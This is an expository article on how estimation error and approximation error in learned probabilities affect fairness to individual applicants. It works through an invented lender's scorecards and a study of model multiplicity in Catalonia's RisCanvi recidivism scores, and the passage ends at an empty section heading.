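# Estimation error and approximation error in learned probabilities, and what each does to the fairness of individual decisions

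## The true probability, the learned one, and the two errors between them

A learned probability is an estimate, based on records of other people, of how likely some outcome is for one person. Banks use learned probabilities of default to decide who gets a loan, doctors use those of heart disease to decide who gets treatment, and prison services use those of reoffending in decisions about release. The estimate can miss the true probability for two reasons. Estimation error arises because the records are finite, so chance patterns in them affect the estimate. Approximation error arises when the method can only return functions of a certain form and the truth does not have that form. Either error gives the person a wrong number, but the two need different repairs and are unfair to people in different ways.

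### The pieces, for a lender

A lender wants to predict which applicants will default. For each past borrower, it has a record of features x, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and an outcome, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. The true probability function, p(x), is the share of all people with features x who default, so p(x) = 0.2 means that one in five of them defaults.

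The value of p therefore depends on which features the lender records. Two applicants with identical features have the same p(x), even if one of them is about to lose their job. Nobody can observe p directly, either. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, makes this point about medicine, where we can observe whether a patient has the event but not the underlying risk. The lender can only estimate p by averaging over many similar borrowers.

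A learning method chooses from a limited set of functions of x, called its hypothesis class, such as all scorecards that add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability (logistic regression), or all decision trees with at most three questions in a row. The best function in the class, f*, is the one with the lowest expected error over the whole population. Finding it would take data on the whole population, but the method has only a sample. The function it returns from that sample is the learned function, f-hat.

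The usual measure of error for probabilities is the Brier score: take the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, square it, and average over people. Suppose an applicant's true probability is 0.2 and the lender predicts exactly that. A default then costs 0.64 and a repayment 0.04, so the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A prediction of 0.3 for the same applicant gives 0.17, and no prediction gives less than 0.16. In general, as Hoessly's calculation implies, the expected score of a prediction f for someone with true probability p is

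p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the price of being wrong. The first is there even for a perfect prediction.

Write R(f) for the expected Brier score of a function f over the whole population. The amount by which the learned function does worse than the truth, its excess risk, splits in two:

R(f-hat) − R(p) = [R(f*) − R(p)] + [R(f-hat) − R(f*)]

The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace the split to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and note that it holds for any measure of error, not only squared error. Only the estimation error depends on which sample the lender has.

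Some authors split the second bracket further, because training may stop before it reaches the function that fits the sample best. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the remaining gap as a third source of error, optimisation error, and notes that many analyses assume it is zero. Here it stays in the second bracket, because the distinction matters to an applicant only if someone proposes training the model for longer.

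Neither bracket can be negative, because p is the best possible function and f* is the best in its class. But the brackets are averages, and for a single applicant the two errors can have opposite signs and cancel. If p(x) = 0.20, f*(x) = 0.30 and f-hat(x) = 0.21, the restricted class raised the estimate by ten percentage points and the random sample lowered it by nine. This applicant got a nearly correct estimate by luck, and more data would have made it worse.

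*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which the second bracket equals the average squared distance between f-hat and f*. Linear classes meet this condition, but decision trees of limited depth do not meet it in general, and for them the bracket is only a difference between two scores.

### Noise, and the trouble with "irreducible"

The term p(1 − p), averaged over the population, is the noise, the variation in outcomes among people with identical features. It is often by far the largest part of the Brier score. Hoessly simulated batches of 300 outcomes, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.167. Randomly shifting every prediction by up to 0.2 in either direction raised the median to 0.179. The middle 95 per cent of scores ran from 0.144 to 0.190 for the perfect predictions and from 0.156 to 0.203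 for the shifted ones. A lender who sees a single score from 300 loans could therefore hardly tell which kind of model produced it, even though a shift of 0.2 is easily enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

Many authors call noise "irreducible" and the rest "reducible". In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) start from those words and then ask what "reducible" means. Their "approximation uncertainty" is what this text calls estimation error, and their "model uncertainty" is what it calls approximation error. In their example, two classes overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added, so the noise was irreducible only while the second feature was unmeasured.

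The same thing happens with loans. Say a group of applicants has p = 0.2, and the lender then obtains rent records that divide the group into equal halves with p = 0.05 and p = 0.35. The average noise falls from 0.16 to about 0.14, but the noise for the riskier half rises to about 0.23. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, states that in general, useful new features reduce noise on average but can increase it for particular subgroups, and that they typically increase the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

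The word "irreducible" is misleading when applied to approximation error. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One counts approximation error as irreducible because, for a fixed model class, even infinite data would not remove it. The other reserves the word for what no possible model could predict from the features. On the first usage, a lender who picks a crude scorecard could call the resulting mistakes irreducible, although a different scorecard would remove them. The second usage is better for judging decisions about people because it separates mistakes that a different model could remove from noise that would remain under any model using the same features.

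The table shows how the three quantities respond to what a lender can do.

| | More cases of the same kind | A larger hypothesis class | More features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | no change | no change | falls on average |
| Approximation error | no change | falls or stays the same | can go either way |
| Estimation error | falls | usually grows | usually grows |

More cases reduce estimation error provided that the sample comes from the population to which the lender will apply the function. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an extreme example. All the training data come from one kind of case, where outcomes are coin flips, but the prediction concerns another kind, where a hidden fact fixes the outcome. One observation of the second kind would reveal that outcome, but no amount of data of the first kind helps predict it. A bank that has lent only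 to people with a credit history is in a similar position when it assesses people without one. Young also shows that if the missing kind makes up a small share of the sample, the uncertainty does shrink, but the number of cases needed grows in proportion to one over that share. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, list this kind of mismatch as a separate source of error, which is remedied by new data from the setting where the model will be applied.

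### Small classes and large ones

A larger class can remove approximation error, but it tends to raise estimation error because the same sample must be used to choose among far more candidates. With a few hundred loan records and a handful of candidate scorecards, the one that fits best is probably close to the best in the class. With a few hundred records and millions of candidate trees, some will fit very well by chance. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, gives the classic account, in which a small class has low estimation error and high approximation error, and a large class has the reverse.

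The two errors affect applicants differently. A simple scorecard that treats irregular income as a bad sign will overestimate the risk of lending to the same reliable self-employed people each time the lender refits it. A deep tree may estimate their risk correctly on average but still give inaccurate estimates for a different handful of applicants after each refit.

How quickly the error falls as data are added depends on the number of features. Jiao and colleagues report that, for neural networks whose size grows with the sample, the expected squared error falls as n to the power −2β/(2β + d), up to slowly varying factors, where n is the sample size, d the number of features and β a measure of how smooth the true function is. With β = 1, halving the error takes roughly three times as many cases if there is one feature and 64 times as many if there are ten. These rates are for the hardest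 functions of a given smoothness, and the error may fall faster on real lending data, but they explain why adding features to a small dataset can make the estimates worse.

The trade-off is only a tendency. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), by Brady Neal, disputes the textbook picture for neural networks, and Brown and Ali discuss very large models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new cases. Why such models predict well was an open question when they wrote. A lender therefore cannot infer the size of a model's estimation error from its number of parameters.

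### Bias and variance

Another well-known split looks much the same. Imagine drawing many samples of the same size, training on each, and averaging the resulting predictions for one applicant. The bias is the gap between that average and p(x). The variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around the average. The von Luxburg and Schölkopf survey tells its readers that statisticians call approximation error bias and estimation error variance. Brown and Ali show that this is wrong in general. For squared error and a broad family of related measures they prove:

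bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

Estimation error therefore contributes to both bias and variance. Its systematic part, the estimation bias, is the difference in risk between the averaged prediction and f*. For ordinary least squares with a linear class, the estimation bias is zero, so splitting the error into bias and variance gives the same result as splitting it into approximation and estimation error. This may be why people often confuse the two.

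Estimation bias matters most where lenders have little data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, trace it to finite samples and to regularisation, which penalises extreme fits so that the result varies less from sample to sample. This bias arises even when p lies inside the hypothesis class.

Suppose a lender estimates a default rate separately for each group of applicants and allows any rate, so the model class contains the true rates. The lender pulls each group's observed rate towards the overall rate of 0.3, as if the group had 20 extra borrowers who defaulted at that rate. For a group of 20 borrowers with a true rate of 0.1, the estimate averaged over samples is (20 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.2. The pull halves the standard deviation of the estimate for a group of this size, which helps when the true rate is near 0.3, but it makes this safer group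 look, on average, twice as risky as it is.

With 2,000 borrowers in the group, the average estimate is 0.102, so this is not approximation error, because more data removes it. In small samples, though, it behaves like approximation error. Refitting on fresh samples of 20 gives estimates that cluster around 0.2, so anyone who checks only whether the estimates agree will notice little wrong. Jiménez and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates based on disagreement between models miss both this systematic error and approximation error.

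Estimation bias can also be negative. Brown and Ali give the example of decision trees with a single split. The average of several such trees has more than one step, so no single tree in the class can reproduce it, and it may fit better than f*. When they trained increasingly deep trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero beyond depth six while the approximation error was still positive. So an auditor who measures no bias in a lender's method cannot conclude that the model class contains the true probability function.

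### Three complaints

An applicant who thinks a decision unfair might mean any of three things.

The first complaint is that someone similar, meaning someone with the same true probability of default p, was treated differently. Nobody observes p, so an applicant can rarely prove this alone, and the evidence usually comes from many people's repayment records.

The second complaint relies on some other measure of similarity that the parties accept. For example, two applicants might have the same income, debts and payment record but different postcodes, and get different decisions. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) credits the principle of similar treatment for similar individuals to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2012. Their formal version requires a measure of distance between people. This complaint can succeed even against a perfect predictor. If default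 rates differ between the two postcodes, a lender who uses p exactly will treat the two applicants differently, and the agreed measure is the only ground for objecting.

The third is "I would have been treated differently under another sample," which involves no comparison with another person. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues fitted 100 logistic regressions on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, and compared the predictions for two individuals. All 100 models put the first in the same category. They split about evenly on the second, whose prediction would therefore have depended on which model was used. Cooper and colleagues measure this by self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learning process, trained on different samples, agree about a person. It ranges from about one half, when the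 models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. A related idea, leave-one-out unfairness, concerns whether the decision would change if a single other person had been absent from the training data.

The third complaint comes from estimation error, since f* does not change with the sample, but approximation error can create the conditions for it. If a lender refuses everyone above a cut-off of 0.20, an applicant with p(x) = 0.05 would easily qualify on the true probability. But if the model class forces f*(x) up to 0.19, small differences between samples are enough to decide whether the applicant gets the loan. Cooper and colleagues note that a method can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong about a person every time, so agreement between samples does not prove that a decision is correct.

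For the first complaint there is a simple bound. Let e(x) = |f-hat(x) − p(x)| be the absolute error at x. The difference between two people's predictions is the difference between their true probabilities, plus the first person's signed error, minus the second's:

f-hat(x) − f-hat(x') = [p(x) − p(x')] + [f-hat(x) − p(x)] − [f-hat(x') − p(x')]

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so

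|f-hat(x) − f-hat(x')| ≤ |p(x) − p(x')| + e(x) + e(x')

If two applicants both have p = 0.10, and the lender's errors on them are 0.03 and 0.05, their predictions differ by at most 0.08, and only when one error is upward and the other downward. If both are upward, the predictions are 0.13 and 0.15, a gap of 0.02.

When two people have the same true probability, the gap between their learned probabilities is the difference between their signed errors, so an error they share creates no gap. Suppose both have a true risk of 0.10 and the model class overrates both by 0.08. The model then gives both a risk of 0.18, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.15 refuses them both. Both should have had the loan, but comparing them with each other doesn't reveal this because they were treated alike. Finding the error requires comparing them with someone of equal risk whom the model judges correctly, or comparing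 their predicted risk with what later happens to people like them.

The bound also relates individual errors to the overall score, because excess risk under the Brier score is the population average of e(x)². If that average is 0.01, at most 11 per cent of applicants can have an error of 0.3 or more, since 0.01 / 0.09 is about 0.11. The lender cannot tell from the average which applicants these are. The bound also applies only to predictions, and small differences in predictions can lead to different decisions. If two applicants both have p = 0.15 but receive nearly identical predictions of 0.149 and 0.151, only one of them gets the loan at a cut-off of 0.15.

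## A lender with four kinds of applicant: both errors worked out in numbers

The lender in this example is invented, and so are its applicants' true probabilities of default. This lets us calculate both errors exactly, which no real lender can do.

The lender records two features of each applicant, whether they have recently missed a payment and whether their income is irregular. This gives four kinds of applicant, each a quarter of the population. Applicants with both features default with probability 0.60, and the other three kinds default with probability 0.20. One possible explanation is that people on a steady salary soon make up a missed payment, and people with an irregular income who keep up with payments have savings, while people with both features have neither to fall back on. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. If it knew the true probabilities,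 it would refuse only the applicants with both features.

### A separate rate for each kind

Suppose first that the model can give each kind of applicant its own probability of default. The hypothesis class then contains the true probability function, so the approximation error is zero and any error is estimation error. For each kind, the model predicts the share of past borrowers of that kind who defaulted.

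With m past borrowers of a kind, the share has variance p(1 − p)/m around the true probability p. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, derives the same formula for the final groups that a decision tree sorts people into. At p = 0.20 the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(0.16/m) = 0.4/√m. That is 0.08 with 25 past borrowers of each kind, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 400.

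The lender wrongly refuses a kind with p = 0.20 if its observed default rate is above 0.25, which is 0.125√m standard errors above p. By the normal approximation, the probability q of this is about 0.27 at m = 25, 0.11 at m = 100 and 0.006 at m = 400. The approximation is rough when m is small, because 25 borrowers can only produce rates in steps of 0.04. The exact binomial probability is 0.22 at m = 25 and 0.09 at m = 100. With four borrowers of each kind, the approximation gives 0.40 and the exact figure is 0.18. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that problems with the textbook confidence interval built on the same approximation are far more persistent than people had assumed, and they recommend other intervals.

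The lender estimates the rates for an applicant with neither feature and one with only a missed payment from different past borrowers, so the errors in the two rates are independent. It treats the two applicants differently if exactly one of the rates is above 0.25, which has probability 2q(1 − q), or about 0.39, 0.19 and 0.01 at the three sample sizes. The same expression gives the chance that two models trained on separate samples disagree about one person, which is one minus the self-consistency that Cooper and colleagues measure. In the free model, an applicant is therefore as likely to be treated differently from a similar person as to get a different decision from a model trained on another sample, and both become less likely as records accumulate.

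With m fixed, all of this variation comes from chance in past borrowers' outcomes. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, imagine redrawing only the outcomes for the same past borrowers, with the same features. A model fitted to the redrawn outcomes would be as legitimate as the lender's current one, but some different people would get loans.

The effect is large at the sample sizes lenders have used. Surry and Radcliffe (1997), in *Why Size Does Matter in Credit Scoring*, gave each of 100,000 records two random numbers, unrelated to default, and divided the range of each number into ten bands. Across the 100 combinations of bands, the share of bad borrowers ranged from 3.1 to 6.0 per cent, against 4.9 per cent overall. In a random sample of 5,000 records, it ranged from 0 to 13 per cent.

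The invented lender also has an easier job than a real one, because its four kinds of applicant are given in advance. A decision tree has to find its groups from the same records it uses to estimate their probabilities. Cavus estimated that, in three banking datasets, shifts in the tree's boundaries added roughly 7 to 15 times as much variance as chance within the groups.

### A scorecard that adds up points

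An example scorecard from FICO (2018), the American credit-scoring company, gives 75 points to people with no serious delinquency and 10 to people with one in the last five months. It gives 65 points for using under 6 per cent of one's revolving credit and 15 for using 90 per cent or more. The model is additive, meaning that a recent delinquency lowers the score by the same 65 points however much credit the person uses.

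Let the invented lender's model be additive too: a base probability, plus a fixed amount for a missed payment, plus a fixed amount for an irregular income. Any such function satisfies

f(neither) + f(both) = f(missed payment only) + f(irregular income only)

because each side contains the base twice and each amount once. For the true probabilities, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is 0.40. The model has to close this gap of 0.40 by moving predictions away from the truth. Since the Brier score squares errors, the cheapest way is to spread the gap evenly, lowering the two predictions on the left by 0.10 each and raising the two on the right by 0.10 each. Loading all 0.40 onto one kind would cost four times as much.

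| Kind of applicant | True probability | Best additive fit | Correct decision | Additive decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 | 0.10 | approve | approve |
| Missed payment only | 0.20 | 0.30 | approve | refuse |
| Irregular income only | 0.20 | 0.30 | approve | refuse |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.50 | refuse | refuse |

With the best function in its class, the lender wrongly refuses half of its applicants. A logistic scorecard fitted to these four kinds by maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives probabilities of about 0.12, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.52, and therefore leads to the same decisions.

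Surry and Radcliffe illustrate a related pattern, in which each of two features is associated with more bad debt but customers with both have a rather low rate of it. An additive scorecard cannot represent this pattern either, and they think such effects can be a major source of inaccuracy in credit scoring.

The person with neither feature and the person with only a missed payment have the same true risk, but only one gets a loan. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) call a treatment descriptively unfair when two people who differ in one feature have the same true probability but get different decisions because the model's estimates for them differ. Their definition applies whether or not the law protects the feature, so a missed payment counts as much as ethnicity would.

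The gap between this pair's predictions equals the bound. Their true probabilities are the same, and errors of 0.10 in opposite directions make their predictions differ by 0.20. The bound is loose for the two kinds of applicant with a single feature, since it allows a gap of 0.20 but both predictions are 0.30.

The fit also depends on how common each kind is. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes the general point that when the truth is not linear, the slopes of the best linear fit depend on the distribution of the features. Suppose that each feature occurred independently in one applicant in ten instead of one in two. The best additive fit would then be 0.196 for neither, 0.236 for either one alone and 0.276 for both, and every decision would be correct. If each feature occurred in one applicant in five, the prediction for a missed payment alone would be 0.264, and the lender would again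 refuse those applicants. An applicant can therefore lose a loan because the lender's other applicants have changed, even though the applicant's own true probability has not.

### What more records do

With a finite sample, the additive prediction for people with only a missed payment is a mixture of all four observed default rates: three quarters of their own kind's rate, plus a quarter of the rate for neither, plus a quarter of the rate for both, minus a quarter of the rate for irregular income only. Its average over samples is 0.30, and its variance is

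(9 × 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 16m = 0.125/m

The prediction therefore centres 0.05 above the cut-off, with a standard error of about 0.35/√m. It exceeds the cut-off with probability 0.76 at m = 25, 0.92 at m = 100 and 0.998 at m = 400. The prediction for people with neither feature centres on 0.10, far below the cut-off, and exceeds it less than 2 per cent of the time even at m = 25. So the lender treats the pair differently with probability about 0.75, 0.92 and 0.998 at these three values of m.

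| Past borrowers of each kind | Free model: unequal treatment of the pair | Additive model: unequal treatment of the pair | Free model: average squared error | Additive model: average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.0072 | 0.0154 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.0018 | 0.0114 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.0103 |

With more data, a prediction moves towards that of the best function in the model's class. For this applicant, that is 0.20 in the free model, which is correctly below the 0.25 cut-off, and 0.30 in the additive model, so the applicant is wrongly refused. According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), when the linear form is wrong, a predicted value estimates the best linear approximation at that point, not the true average. With few records, chance sometimes pushes the additive prediction below 0.25 and the applicant gets the loan they should have,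 but this becomes less likely as records are added.

Agreement between models does not reveal the problem. The self-consistency of the decision about a person with only a missed payment is 0.61, 0.81 and 0.99 in the free model at the three sample sizes, and about 0.64, 0.86 and 0.995 in the additive one. An auditor looking only at these figures would slightly prefer the additive scorecard. George and colleagues propose a measure called regret, which is the variance of a person's prediction when the outcomes are drawn again. Regret is also lower for the additive model, at 0.125/m against 0.16/m. The lender cannot find the error by simulating new outcomes from its own fitted scorecard either, because the refitted predictions will centre on the same wrong numbers.

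Some ordinary accuracy checks also miss the approximation error. Among all applicants with a missed payment, the best additive fit predicts an average default rate of 0.40, which is the true rate. Its average prediction is also exactly right for all applicants with an irregular income and for the whole population. The lender has to look at combinations of features, or compare default rates across scores, to see that applicants scored 0.10 and applicants scored 0.30 default equally often.

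All these figures assume that records keep arriving for every kind. But a lender sees whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Once it adopts the additive scorecard, it lends only to people with neither feature, so its new records include nobody from the two kinds it wrongly refuses. Similarly, under the free model, if bad luck among the first 25 borrowers pushes one kind's estimated rate above 0.25, the lender stops lending to that kind and never collects the records that would correct the estimate. It does collect such records for a kind it approves by mistake. Wrong refusals caused by estimation error can therefore last unless the lender deliberately makes some loans that the model would turn down.

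### Why a lender with few records might still choose the additive model

The free model's average squared error over the four kinds is the average of three variances of 0.16/m and one of 0.24/m, which is 0.18/m. The additive model estimates three numbers from the same records instead of four, and with equally common kinds this cuts the average variance by a quarter, to 0.135/m. It also carries the squared approximation error of 0.01. The comparison is

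free model: 0.18/m

additive model: 0.01 + 0.135/m

The two models are equally accurate at m = 4.5. With four past borrowers of each kind, the additive model is slightly more accurate (0.044 against 0.045), and with five, the free model is more accurate. Neither is very accurate with so few borrowers, since a typical error of about 0.2 is as large as the probability the lender is trying to estimate.

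The gap of 0.40 that the additive model cannot represent is the interaction between the two features. Its estimate from the four observed rates has a standard error of √(0.72/m), which equals 0.40 at the crossing point, m = 4.5. Leaving the interaction out gives more accurate predictions as long as the interaction is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives the general inequality for linear regression and lists the conditions under which a wrong but smaller model predicts better, including noisy data, weak omitted effects and small samples.

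With four kinds of borrower, the free model needs only about five borrowers of each kind to become the more accurate one, but the number of kinds grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes/no features make 1,024 kinds, so the free model must estimate 1,024 rates, while the additive model estimates 11 numbers. If the average noise stays at 0.18, the average squared approximation error stays at 0.01, and all the kinds are equally common, the free model becomes the more accurate one only at about 18 borrowers of each kind, or more than 18,000 in all. Surry and Radcliffe reported in 1997 that most lenders built their scorecards on a few thousand records, with 5,000 to 20,000 perhaps the most common size. A lender with 10,000 records that chose between these two models by overall accuracy would pick the additive one. Training that model on more records with the same features would not end its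 unequal treatment of applicants.

The lender can also blend the two models' predictions. Hector (2026), in *How useful is a wrong model?*, derives the weight that minimises the blend's squared error. For the invented lender, the best weight on the free model is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.18/m), which is 0.47 at m = 4, 0.85 at m = 25 and 0.96 at m = 100. At m = 4 the blend has an average squared error of 0.039, lower than either model alone. The blend's average prediction for a person with only a missed payment is about 0.25 at m = 4, 0.215 at m = 25 and 0.204 at m = 100, so the error it inherits from the additive model shrinks as records accumulate.

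The blend does little for equal treatment when m is small. At m = 25, the lender still treats the two applicants differently with probability about 0.38, compared with 0.39 under the free model. The best weight also depends on the size of the approximation error, which a real lender does not know. Hector proposes a way to estimate the weight from the data.

### Adding the interaction

The direct repair is to give the additive model one more number, which it adds only when both features are present. The best fit is then a base of 0.20, with 0 added for a missed payment, 0 for an irregular income, and an additional 0.40 when both are present. This reproduces the true probabilities, so the approximation error is zero. With only two features, the repaired model is equivalent to the free model, so it has the same estimation error. The repair lowers the probability of unequal treatment from 0.75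 to 0.39 at m = 25, and from 0.998 to 0.01 at m = 400.

With ten features the repair is much more worthwhile, because adding one interaction means estimating 12 numbers instead of 11. But it is hard to know which of the 45 possible pairs to add. Even with two features, the lender needs about 18 borrowers of each kind before an interaction of 0.40 is twice its standard error, and about 35 for an 80% chance that the usual significance test will detect it. Between 5 and 35 borrowers of each kind, including the interaction would make the predictions more accurate, but a lender who waits for a significant result would often leave it out. Searching many pairs also turns up false interactions, as the default rates that Surry and Radcliffe got from random numbers suggest.

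Surry and Radcliffe also describe segmentation, which means building separate scorecards for different parts of the population. If the invented lender builds one scorecard for people who have missed a payment and another for people who have not, it gets the same four free rates. Surry and Radcliffe argue that interaction variables and segmentation both need larger samples than a plain scorecard, and that finding unknown interactions needs larger samples still. According to FICO, capturing interactions and segments in a scorecard takes considerable manual effort.

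Moving the cut-off is easier. If the lender refused only applicants scored above 0.40, the additive fit of 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50 would produce the correct decision for every kind. But to choose 0.40, the lender would have to know that people scored 0.30 default at a rate of 0.20, and a lender that knew this could correct the predictions themselves. The wrong predictions would also still do harm wherever the lender used them for more than a yes or no. If it set interest rates by predicted risk, it would charge people with a single missed payment for a risk of 0.30 and people with neither feature for a risk of 0.10, although both groups default at a rate of 0.20.

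## Recidivism scores in Catalonia: when equally accurate models disagree about a prisoner

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) asked how far a prisoner's result depends on which of many equally accurate models the prison service happens to adopt. Nobody knows a prisoner's true probability of reoffending, so Singh and Castillo could only compare models with one another and with what people did after release.

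RisCanvi uses 43 features. Twenty are static, such as the age at which the person's criminal activity began, and 23 are dynamic, such as education or drug use, which can change during a sentence. A logistic regression combines them into a predicted risk, and cut-offs sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers use the level when they evaluate the prisoner, and judges consider it when they decide on parole or how strict the conditions of a sentence should be.

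A released prisoner counts as a recidivist only if they go back to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Checking this by hand is slow, so the prison service has rarely updated RisCanvi's training data. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal rules, and it reproduced the official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. Their dataset has 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 39 per cent of which ended in a return to prison. It is 17 times larger than RisCanvi's training set.

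They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent returned. They trained them on 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, plus 1,958 people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already returned. They had to leave out everyone else released in those four years because five years had not yet passed since their release, so nobody knew which of them would return.

### Seventy-eight scorecards

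The hypothesis class was deliberately small. Like the lender's scorecard, each model is additive. It gives every feature a whole number of points, adds them up, and labels the person a likely recidivist if the total passes a cut-off. The points cannot be negative, so a worse entry never lowers the score and progress in prison never raises it.

Singh and Castillo ran an optimisation program ten times from different random starting points. From each result they searched for other scorecards whose training error was at most 0.01 higher, and kept those with nearly the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This gave 78 scorecards. There may be many more, because the search was not exhaustive and the program never proved that it had found the best scorecard. Statisticians call the full set of models close to the best a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film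 in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set give the same person different predictions.

The table shows results for the 2019 releases, in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of recidivists labelled correctly and the share of non-recidivists labelled correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-recidivists wrongly labelled | Recidivists missed |
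|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5 | 55.3 | 5.2 | 84.3 |
| Boosted decision trees | 63.6 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 12.1 |
| Point scorecards, before the search for smaller group gaps | 64.6 | 70.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 |

RisCanvi has the highest accuracy in the table, but labelling nobody a recidivist would have been right 71 per cent of the time. RisCanvi missed most of the people who returned to prison. Its lower balanced accuracy may come partly from a high cut-off rather than from ranking prisoners poorly, since these figures measure only yes-or-no labels.

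The scorecards did about as well as the boosted trees, even though only the trees can represent interactions between features. This suggests that the approximation error from adding up points is small here on average, though it could still be large for an uncommon type of prisoner.

### How much they could disagree, and how much they did

Two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people. Suppose two scorecards each mislabel 35 of 100 prisoners. They agree about everyone if they mislabel the same 35, and they disagree about 70 prisoners if their mistakes do not overlap.

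Singh and Castillo derive the worst case for any number of models, K. If r of the models mislabel a person, the other K − r label that person correctly, so r(K − r) pairs of models disagree. For a given average error rate L, there are most disagreeing pairs when every person receives about the same number of wrong labels, μ = KL. The average chance that two of the models agree about a person is therefore at least

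1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where δ is the fractional part of μ. With 78 models and an error rate of 0.35, about that of the point scorecards in the table, μ is 27.3 and the minimum comes to 0.54. Models that assigned labels by tossing a coin would agree half the time, so accuracy at this level guarantees almost nothing about agreement.

The measured agreement among the 78 scorecards was 0.91. All of them gave the same label to nearly 70 per cent of the people released in 2019. For the other 30 per cent, the average chance of agreement works out at about 0.7, and most of these people had scores near the cut-off. The points assigned to many features varied widely from one scorecard to the next.

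Agreement was high because the models made largely the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that requiring non-negative points and small gaps between groups may have narrowed the set of models. Requiring small gaps between groups does not always have that effect. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that methods which pursue only accuracy and equal treatment of groups can increase predictive multiplicity even while the accuracy and group fairness figures look good.

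When scorecards make the same mistakes, their agreement does not help the people they mislabel. Some of these mistakes come from noise, as when a low-risk person reoffends. Others may be approximation error common to all additive scorecards. Singh and Castillo varied the starting point of the search but trained all 78 scorecards on the same releases, so 0.91 does not measure all of the estimation error.

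### Retraining on new samples

Earlier work by Cooper and colleagues varied the training sample to estimate self-consistency, the chance that two models trained on different samples agree about a person. They drew records at random, with replacement, from a single dataset to make many training sets of the same size, typically 101, and trained a model on each. If B₁ of the B models predict yes and B₀ predict no, the estimate for that person is 1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B − 1)]. They repeated the procedure on ten different splits of the data into training and test records.

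On the COMPAS data, with random forests (which combine many decision trees), about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means the models split more evenly than about 82 to 18 on their cases. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss. Predictions were more consistent on an older census dataset used to predict income, where most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, although predictions for men were less consistent than predictions for women.

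The Catalan scorecards look much more stable than the COMPAS forests, but the two studies differ in several ways. Random forests are far more flexible than point scorecards, and Cooper and colleagues redrew the training records. The RisCanvi study still shows that most predictions need not be arbitrary when many models are equally accurate. To find out how much a prisoner's label depends on the sample, someone would have to redraw the Catalan releases and repeat the search for equally accurate models.

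### Ties that more records would not break

Models trained on different samples disagree mostly because of estimation error, and if the model class has a single best function, the disagreement shrinks as records accumulate. But if the class does not contain the true probability function, several different functions can be equally good.

Two equally accurate models can disagree about the invented lender's applicants, who default with probability 0.60 if they have both a missed payment and an irregular income, and 0.20 otherwise. Suppose one model uses only missed payments and the other uses only irregular income. Each predicts 0.40 for people who have its feature and 0.20 for everyone else. By symmetry, the two models have the same Brier score. Yet at a cut-off of 0.25, the lender would refuse an applicant with a missed payment but a regular income under the first model and approve them under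 the second. More records would not break the tie, but a model that can use both features would, because only the true probability function has the lowest possible Brier score.

Two other sources of disagreement would remain even with unlimited data. A tolerance of 0.01 admits scorecards slightly worse than the best, however many records there are. And when a person's true probability is exactly at the point where both labels have the same expected harm, models judged only on their labels can disagree about that person without either being worse.

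If two models give clearly different probabilities to a large group of people, the outcomes in that group will show that at least one model is wrong. A procedure for reconciling them uses those outcomes to correct the models.

### Whether the disagreement reaches the decision

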